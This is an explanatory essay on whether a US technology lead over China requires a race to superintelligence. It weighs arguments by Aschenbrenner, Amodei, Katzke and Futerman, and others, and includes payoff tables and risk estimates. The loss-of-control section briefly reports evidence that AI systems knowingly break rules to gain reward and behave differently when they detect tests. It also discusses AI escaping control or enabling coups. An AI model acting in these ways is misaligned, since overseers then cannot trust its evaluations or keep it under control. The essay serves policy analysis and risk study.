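# Whether an American technology lead over China requires a race to superintelligence

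## What a general lead is and what a race to superintelligence is

Most American policymakers want the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Some people specifically want an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguished these two aims. They wrote that the dominant view in American politics was that the country should preserve "a general technological advantage over China", and held that a country can pursue this advantage without entering an "ASI-specific race". Most of their paper argues that such a race would also defeat its own purpose.

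The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) states the general aim, repeated from the previous year's National Security Strategy, to "remain the world's most scientifically and technologically advanced and innovative country". Its concerns are also broad: control of critical minerals, theft of intellectual property, fragile supply chains and slow military procurement. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly linked AI leadership to "dominance across many domains". Outside government, *Tech Edge* (Featherston, 2026), a playbook from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that winning the technology race "is not about any single breakthrough".

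The narrower aim also has official support. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman saw this as a sign that the racing view was gaining influence, though they thought it had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. The commission's stated goal was general intelligence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

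### The terms

The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans define. That plausibly includes both a spam filter and a chatbot that writes software. The dispute over superintelligence mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run them on compute, which means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they supply. More compute allows bigger training runs, more experiments and more copies of a finished model running at once.

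Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds that level. Katzke and Futerman cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the concept. A country with AGI has roughly the equivalent of a very large supply of additional skilled workers. Its gains depend on where it puts them to work, so Katzke and Futerman allow that the advantage might go to the state that spreads AGI through its economy, even if another state develops it first. They also think several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, could plausibly bring similar economic benefits.

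The usual account is that AI would go from human level to far beyond it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that builds the next, stronger AI. Each stronger system is a better researcher, so its successor arrives sooner or improves by more. Whether this loop speeds up depends on what limits research. Better AI researchers remove the limit if good ideas are scarce, but if compute is scarce, they still have to wait for their experiments to run. The blogger Scott Alexander gave compute as his reason for doubting an explosive version of the loop in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay he wrote before GPT-5 was released. People in the industry now talk about the loop as something that could happen in the near future. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that it is hard to imagine humanity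 keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to overpower any rival, including its nuclear deterrent. This is a demanding standard. Two nuclear powers can differ a great deal in strength and still deter each other, because the weaker one can credibly threaten to destroy cities in return. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet:

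- It must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability. If the improvement came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. They could also see where the project was heading and use coercion or force to stop it.
- It must undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet both. They do not try to show it.

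### Cars and the atomic bomb

A race to superintelligence is a deliberate effort to build superintelligence before a rival does, based on the belief that getting there first is decisive. A general technological lead means being ahead in many technologies and in how the economy and the armed forces use them. The two differ on four points.

| | General technological lead | Race to superintelligence |
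|---|---|---|
| What the country pursues | Strength in many technologies and in their use | One kind of system |
| Finish line | None; rivals keep overtaking and catching up | The moment one side has the system |
| Second place | Still pays, often nearly as well as first | May be worth little, or leave the loser at the winner's mercy |
| Speed | One advantage among several, alongside cost, quality and wide use | Comes before almost everything else, since months could settle the outcome |

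Cars are an example of the left-hand column. Alexander asks who won the automobile race. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, and Mannheim and Detroit still make cars. But Toyota and Tesla matter just as much today, every developed country has cars, and in his view cars did not change the balance of power between countries. He gives the same account of electricity, which made Thomas Edison a fortune but gave America no special advantage. American car policy isn't designed around a fear that China will reach some final stage of the technology first.

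Here Alexander goes further than most supporters of a general lead would. If electricity did nothing for the relative power of nations, being ahead in technologies of that kind would hardly be worth a national strategy. Someone who wants a general lead has to believe that many modest advantages add up, in income or in military strength, even though no single one is decisive. That belief is compatible with everything in the table, and conflicts only with the claim that such technologies give a nation no relative advantage.

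His example of a race in the strict sense is the atomic bomb. He calls nuclear weapons "a binary technology", meaning that a country either has them or does not. The United States' enemies had only ordinary explosives when it built the bomb, because there is no slightly worse nuclear weapon that destroys half a city. When it built stealth bombers, they had planes that were slightly less stealthy. He argues that AI resembles the stealth bomber for most purposes, and that a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI. The exception is a threshold past which AI rapidly improves itself. A country six months behind China could then wake up to find that China had developed fusion power and starships overnight, which is why speed matters so much to anyone who expects such a threshold.

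But even the bomb fits the right-hand column imperfectly. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test, and gained a deterrent despite coming second. For a race to superintelligence to be worth winning in the way its supporters expect, superintelligence, unlike the bomb, would have to give the winner an advantage that the runner-up could not cancel by finishing later.

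AGI is hard to place in either column. Katzke and Futerman argue that if it spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep relative military parity by developing and using it themselves. In that case, a crash programme for AGI, such as the one the commission proposed, would apply the methods used to build the atomic bomb to a technology that spreads more like electricity. The proposal makes more sense if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, which depends on recursive self-improvement.

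### Three meanings of "requires"

Someone who says that an American lead over China requires a race to superintelligence could mean any of three things:

- Superintelligence is the only source of a lead. A country could be ahead in batteries, drones, medicine and everyday AI and still hold nothing that lasts, because whoever gets superintelligence overtakes all of it at once. For this to be right, superintelligence has to confer a decisive advantage, and the gains from everything short of it have to be small by comparison.
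- Any effort to lead ends up building superintelligence. Nobody has to intend it. Companies improve their commercial models with the same chips and much the same methods that might one day produce superintelligence, so a country that keeps improving its AI gets there unless it finds somewhere to stop. This is a claim about engineering.
- A rival will build superintelligence, so abstaining forfeits the lead. A general lead might serve America perfectly well in a world where nobody had superintelligence. The trouble is that China would not leave the world that way. This is a claim about China's aims and abilities, and about whether each government could check that the other was holding back.

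These two claims are more independent than the debate usually suggests. The claim that a rival's superintelligence would forfeit the lead depends on superintelligence giving a decisive advantage. If the gains came slowly enough for others to catch up, the United States would lose something, perhaps a lot, by letting China get there first, but it would not lose everything. The engineering claim doesn't depend on a decisive advantage, because commercial development could gradually lead to superintelligence whether or not superintelligence wins wars. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive but still oppose racing for it. They also deny that commercial development will inevitably lead there, since in their view a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications". They wrote that in 2024, and two-year-old evidence is probably least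 useful for judging the engineering claim.

Alexander has a complaint that applies to several of these positions. He says many people treat AI as just another technology when someone raises its dangers, but as a race that cannot wait when someone proposes a delay. If AI is like cars, a delay loses a little market share. If it has a threshold worth racing to, that threshold also makes it much harder to keep the system doing what its makers want, because there would be no time to correct one version before a vastly stronger one replaced it. So an argument for a general lead can't simply assume the urgency of a race to superintelligence.

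Later sections test each reading. The sections on adoption and on decisive advantage cover the claim about the only source of a lead. Those on holding back and on technical lines cover the engineering claim, and those on China's aims and on the race's self-defeating logic cover the claim about the rival.

### The order that renamed AI

Until the autumn of 2026, an official's choice of words gave at least some hint of which goal they meant. Trump then began applying "super intelligence" to AI in general, although superintelligence was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Trump had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly and then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first option won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to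 call AI 'super intelligence'*.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. Trump directed every executive department and agency to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". This applies, to the "maximum extent permitted by law", to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. His stated reason was that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, and so represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

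The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), which is broad enough to include spam filters. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), advised clients that the order changes federal terminology but leaves the scope of existing law unchanged until Congress amends it. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants still use the old term. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warned organisations that they would now have to keep track of both terms, which sometimes mean the same technology and sometimes don't.

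Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. Kratsios was to include possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes and any further executive action he thought appropriate. No report of a submission seems to have appeared by 6 December, so it is unclear whether he met the deadline. A narrow definition could restore the legal distinction between superintelligence and AI in general, but one that copied the existing definition of AI would write the confusion into law.

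In the meantime, Giella's *Newsweek* article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that officials were mostly complying with the rebrand, but that some of the largest agencies were using both "AI" and "Super Intelligence". The State Department calls Pax Silica, its programme for securing the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their descriptions. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities, where "SI" presumably means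 AI in general rather than a machine that outthinks humanity.

Some politicians have refused to use the new term. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California said that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to or have reached "the high bar of super intelligence". Others use the word in its older sense. Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a proposal by two progressive members of Congress to outlaw superintelligence. Under the executive branch's definition, that proposal would outlaw nearly all AI.

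It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read a policy of general AI leadership as a race to superintelligence. Trump's January 2025 order made it American policy to sustain "global AI dominance" and took its definition of AI from the same paragraph of the U.S. Code (the trade-law website CustomsMobile reproduces the text). In the new vocabulary, that policy becomes a commitment to dominance in Super Intelligence, although what the government has undertaken to do hasn't changed. On 23 September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that continued advances in SI offer large opportunities for growth, science and national competitiveness. A foreign diplomat who knew only the older sense of the word could reasonably have taken this as an announcement that the United States was racing to build superintelligence. Readers now have to look at what the government funds, permits and forbids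 to learn which goal an American policy serves.

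## The case for reaching superintelligence first

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it. By contrast, he calls leadership in technologies such as hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", because the United States could fall behind in them and still keep the military balance by making up the loss elsewhere.

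Aschenbrenner's argument rests on how much superintelligence would speed up research. He expects it to supply the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what such a lead means in war, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as lopsided, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

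Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest case, a nuclear rival. He suggests that in that case better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming warhead. These are guesses about technology that nobody has yet, and they are examined in the section on decisive advantage.

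He also argued that America could easily lose its lead. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it could build more data centres than America. It could also steal American technology, because security at the American labs was so poor. He admitted that he did not know the Chinese government's intentions, but wanted the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He now has a financial stake in some of his forecasts. According to a course page at Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he then founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

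Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a milder position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark attacks this position in *The Hopium Wars*, where he quotes the key passage. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which he called the stick, and the carrot would be a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported it. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

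Amodei's claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that Amodei treats military superiority as one of two kinds of leverage, along with economic leverage. In his view, a temporary advantage could be enough if the coalition used it to win other countries over. He published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. According to The Decoder, its central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The section on holding back covers his 2026 essays.

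The third source of the racing view is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed a crash programme to reach AGI. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

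The chapter's other recommendations are about a general technology lead, and deal with biotechnology, quantum technology, batteries, humanoid robots and Chinese investors on the boards of American start-ups. The commission found the two countries neck-and-neck overall, but it proposed a crash programme in AI, where it found the United States ahead in models, advanced chips and total compute. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner behind the idea, explained why in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them.

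The commission has since put more weight on export controls and data. Its next annual report led its trade proposals with export control enforcement, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 staff paper, repeated the commission's definition of AGI but warned mostly about the industrial data that China gathers by using AI in its factories. By August 2026 Kuiken was calling a national data strategy "our most important" recommendation, according to a Reuters interview relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, 2026). The commission's list of topics for its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* includes data and "the AI tech stack", but not AGI.

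### Four premises

None of these three set out the argument step by step. Its critics did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else does. A country that races avoids anything that would slow its own frontier development, and tries to slow its competitors'. They write about AGI, but say the same reasoning applies to any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage, which includes superintelligence. They find four assumptions behind the view, and the argument fails in a different place if you drop each one:

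1. It is technically feasible to build such AI soon. If it is many decades away, there is no hurry. The United States can fund basic research and carry on competing in the technologies that exist.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors don't gets a decisive advantage. Without this, there is no finish line, and coming second is survivable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that nobody runs a "GDP race", and add that the other countries could at least jointly hold off the winner.
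3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage. If the likely winner would leave everyone else alone, coming second is tolerable. An American might feel this way about Britain.
4. Someone else is racing, or probably will. If nobody is, the United States can take its time and still get there first.

Few people in Washington would dispute the third premise where China is concerned. Aschenbrenner gives an unusual defence of it. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines, and so never again face a coup or a revolt. He says his case doesn't rest only on American values being better, since he doesn't know what the right values are. He wants the winner to be a system that can still correct its mistakes.

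The fourth premise is usually a precaution more than a finding. Kuiken and Aschenbrenner say that America should assume China will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race was under way, and the section on China's aims covers the evidence. A precaution makes sense if it carries little risk, but this one could be risky because an American crash programme might persuade China to start its own.

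Together, the four premises produce what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racing view with these payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
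| United States races | United States 4, China 0 | 2 each |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by not racing. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by not racing. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The argument depends heavily on the zero, which stands for being at the mercy of a rival with a decisive advantage and so rests on the second and third premises. If the runner-up could catch up within a few years and the zero became a 2.5, America would do better to hold back even if China raced, because it would avoid the dangers of a close race and lose only some ground. The twos are also open to dispute, and the next section covers the argument that they are too high.

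### Why a general lead might not be enough

A supporter of a general lead could reply that America should forgo superintelligence and stay ahead in everything else. There are two arguments that this is impossible.

Frontier models are general. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that the boundary between specialised and general AI is blurring, as general systems take over jobs that specialised ones used to do. A company that wants to sell the best coding assistant, legal researcher and lab assistant therefore mostly works on one model. That model can also help build its successor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably an early stage of recursive self-improvement. A firm that improves its coding agent for ordinary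 customers also speeds up its own research.

This argument seems right about the direction of commercial work, but it does much less to establish the pace or whether a country has to reach superintelligence first. A firm could sell an excellent coding agent and still refuse to let it run AI research without supervision, if somebody can draw that line and enforce it. And if ordinary product development already leads to superintelligence, the government doesn't need to pay anyone to pursue it, so supporters of a crash programme have to justify public money on grounds of speed, security or control.

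The other argument is that AI speeds up all research, so whoever leads in AI soon leads in everything. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. If the United States reached ten times the normal pace of research two years before China, it would do 20 years' worth of research in that time while China did two, and so pull ahead by 18 years. A six-month head start would give it four and a half years, and a three-year head start would give it 27, which is about the size of the lead in the Gulf War.

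By the same arithmetic, America could close a five-year Chinese lead in some other technology in about seven months. This is the strongest reason to think that a general lead depends on the race to superintelligence. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma models an economic version of this idea, in which a temporary first-mover lead in AGI turns into lasting dominance.

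But the arithmetic covers only research, and much of technological strength depends on production. The commission found that China leads at every stage of the battery supply chain. An American lab with a brilliant new battery design would still have to find the minerals and build the plants. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' more general point that even the best ideas have to get through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove much of this obstacle, with factories building more factories and the economy growing by tens of percent a year. His argument therefore depends on fast progress in robotics as well as in AI. If factories and mines keep their ordinary pace, the leader in AI will have a large lead in designs but a much smaller one in equipment, and its rivals will have years to copy the designs.

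### A lead that can be spent

Many people who want America to race to superintelligence also think it could be catastrophic. They worry in particular about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. They still favor racing because they think a country with a large lead can slow down when it matters without losing that lead.

Aschenbrenner imagines the leader pausing for six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, or moving much of its compute from making AI stronger to making it safe. A leader with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month pause, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind. He thinks this difference could easily decide whether things go well.

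Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, but don't accept, a related argument for slowing down late rather than early. Alignment research may depend on very capable AI, because researchers need strong systems to study and can use them to do some of the research. If so, a country that uses a year of its lead to delay now, with weaker models, makes less progress on alignment than if it used that year near the end.

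Some people also argue for speed because they think the period before AGI is itself dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who disagree over whether the worst risks come from the race or from the ambiguity of this period, when neither side knows how strong the other is. If the ambiguity is the greater danger, that is some reason to get through the period quickly.

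The main objection is that a close race leaves the leader no time to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner agrees, writing that with a two-month lead America would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly rush ahead, and that even a narrow win would probably be a pyrrhic victory. His argument therefore favors having a large lead, and supports racing only if racing would produce one.

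There are reasons to doubt that racing gives the leader more time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Safety researchers would then have half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaced it, so they would have done less work by the time any given level of danger arrived. The racer would lose this time even before it had a lead. A rival could also erase the lead suddenly by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which would let it catch up without doing the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five reliably keeps out the best-resourced state hackers.

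As a precaution, Kuiken wants officials to assume that China may at any moment turn out to be further ahead than they thought. Officials who believe that can never be sure they have enough of a lead to pause. They will see every month of caution as a month China could be using to catch up, so they will keep postponing the pause that justified the race.

Aschenbrenner replies that America can widen its lead and keep it. He would secure the labs against spies, build the data centres in the United States rather than in dictatorships, and pool the efforts of the democracies. He also sees no good alternative, because he expects any early treaty to collapse. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a side that cheated could win outright.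 He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. China would accept a non-proliferation regime in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

This answers some of the objection. Better security would protect a lead, and a country that knew it was two years ahead could pause without losing its lead. But stopping theft and denying chips to a rival widen the lead without America going faster, so someone who opposes the race can support both. Going faster is the remaining way to widen the lead, and the one most likely to make China hurry as well. The plan to negotiate late also depends on China waiting quietly while it loses, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous".

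### A state project or a national champion

People who want America to reach superintelligence first disagree about who should build it. In *The Project*, another chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He finds it absurd to leave superintelligence to start-ups: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, rather than be literally nationalised. The government would deal with the companies roughly as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Civilian uses would come later, as nuclear power came after the bomb. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and as of December 2026 the leading labs are still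 separate, competing companies.

Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on this merger because a national lead over China doesn't belong to any single company. If one American lab is two years ahead of China but three months ahead of another American lab, it can't pause for six months without losing its lead to the other lab. Someone has to be able to make all the American labs pause together. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up with the speed of events, so he wants a single chain of command.

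*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is a longer study of what such a project would need. It calls for oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked, and for an economic "offramp" that would eventually bring its benefits to ordinary Americans. It also points out that the government can't leave security until the end, because infrastructure takes years to build and nobody can redesign chips overnight, yet the expense is hard to justify before officials believe that superintelligence is coming.

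The commission's proposal was looser than its comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. Kuiken told Axios that the programme would have to contract with AI companies, as the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had with industry, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". That is a reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but only if humans can control it.

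Others only want American firms to stay in front. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America leads China and will continue to. Zuckerberg's two aims almost exactly match the two priorities in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing. But someone who wanted only a general lead could say the same things about chips or cars, and neither man proposes a finish line or a state programme in these statements.

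The difference between a crash programme and government support for private firms matters most for safety. A crash programme would advance AI faster than the market does, but it would at least give somebody the authority to stop. If the government only helps American firms stay ahead, their customers and competitors set the pace, and no one can use the lead to be more cautious unless the firms agree to slow down together or the law makes them.

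## The case that the race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence while accepting the belief that drives it, that superintelligence would be decisive. They add the premise that governments know this, then ask what would happen to a country that tried to build it first. They call this an internal critique. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks superintelligence wouldn't be decisive, but that person has no reason to race.

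The paper argues that a country racing to superintelligence would face three dangers in turn. A rival might attack before the project succeeded. The builders might lose control of the system. If they kept control, they might have enough power to overthrow their own government. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the paper for general readers, describes these as successive barriers that make "winning" nearly impossible.

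### Attack by the side that is losing

On these assumptions, a nuclear power that sees a rival close to superintelligence is about to lose its deterrent, so it would have to act before the rival finished. All-out nuclear war would be about as bad for China as defeat, so Katzke and Futerman expect a more limited attack. China might try cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would rather lose the project than escalate. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

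They see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing for it, and America has no reason to race either.
- America hides its progress. This looks hard, since China could watch electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China thinks it can still win. That keeps the peace only if the race is very close, and then neither side has time to spare for safety.

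Spying creates a related dilemma. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a superintelligence project could be perfectly secure either. If China can steal the research or the model weights, it keeps pace cheaply, and American spending advances both programmes. If security prevents theft, China falls behind and has to consider force. Strict security also makes an attack easier, because it tends to concentrate the work in one place.

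The dilemma is weaker between these extremes. A project might leak just enough to keep China a year behind and hopeful of catching up, while still giving America a usable lead. But that lead would have to be large enough to allow a pause for safety and small enough not to frighten China, and nobody knows whether any lead could meet both conditions.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) also count war among the dangers of a race, but are less sure that anyone would attack a nuclear power over AI. They argue that officials may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and the paper finds it hard to imagine either starting a war to stop "ostensibly harmless activity" by the other. On this last point it cites Burdette and Demelash's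 *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper.

Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction have no reason to race for it, so their disbelief does little to support the case for racing. The difficulty of an attack and the fear of retaliation matter more, since they would restrain even a government that accepted all of Katzke and Futerman's assumptions. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

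War could also start by mistake. Spies can count missiles, but nobody can measure AI capabilities with much precision, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might also let machines decide when to launch them, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The risk of war seems real even if a deliberate strike on American data centres is unlikely.

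### Loss of control and power at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that expecting a superintelligence to be decisive is a reason to worry more about people losing control of it. They take no position on how likely that loss of control is. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it stopped obeying. To be decisive, it would have to be far ahead of both today's armies and every other frontier AI, which suggests a rapid jump in capability that would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

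The claim about severity is close to true by definition. The claim about likelihood is harder to assess, because speed makes control more difficult but we don't know whether it raises the risk from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 50%. For evidence on how high the risk might be, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Frontier systems can often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. This evidence doesn't establish a probability for superintelligence, but it makes a figure near zero hard to defend.

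If the system stays under human control, the people in charge of it have the same advantage over the rest of America as over China. They might be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, and any of them could stage a coup much more easily than anyone can today. The obedient machines that Aschenbrenner feared in a foreign dictator's hands would be just as useful to an American one. Katzke and Futerman compare the system to soldiers, because we might want both to refuse illegal orders. To do that, the system would need principles that override its operators' instructions. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, which a secret crash programme wouldn't allow.

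Someone who favours racing could answer that a risk of dictatorship at home is better than Chinese domination. This danger is also hard to reconcile with the paper's model, in which states care above all about survival. A state can survive the end of its democracy, and the officials who would gain power might welcome that change. So the danger gives American citizens a strong reason to oppose a race, but it is a weaker reason to expect their government to avoid one.

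### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

A race can be dangerous and still be a country's best choice. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival counts those outcomes as equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because the risk of disaster is 10% if it builds and 20% if it stops.

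An agreement could lower the chance that China builds superintelligence. If inspections cut that chance from 20% to 5%, stopping would carry a 5% risk and building would still carry 10%, so the same self-interested government would stop. It would stop as long as the chance fell below 10%, even if it didn't trust China completely or put humanity ahead of the nation.

The example leaves out the other two dangers. If there is also a 6% chance that building provokes a disastrous war and a 6% chance that it ends in dictatorship at home, the chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 80%. Building would then be roughly as risky as stopping, even without an agreement.

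It also places America at the very end of the race, when building first is certain to shut China out. Earlier in the race, America might lose, which is the first danger Rendall and colleagues list. If America has a 70% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing control after it wins, its chance of disaster is 30% plus 7%, or 37%. Starting a race would then make sense only if China had more than a 37% chance of building superintelligence if America held back.

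Someone who thinks China is already racing would put that chance much higher than 20%, perhaps at 80%. On those numbers America should race, and restraint would be the safer choice only if an agreement greatly changed Chinese behaviour.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn the racers' prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs, with America's given first:

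| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

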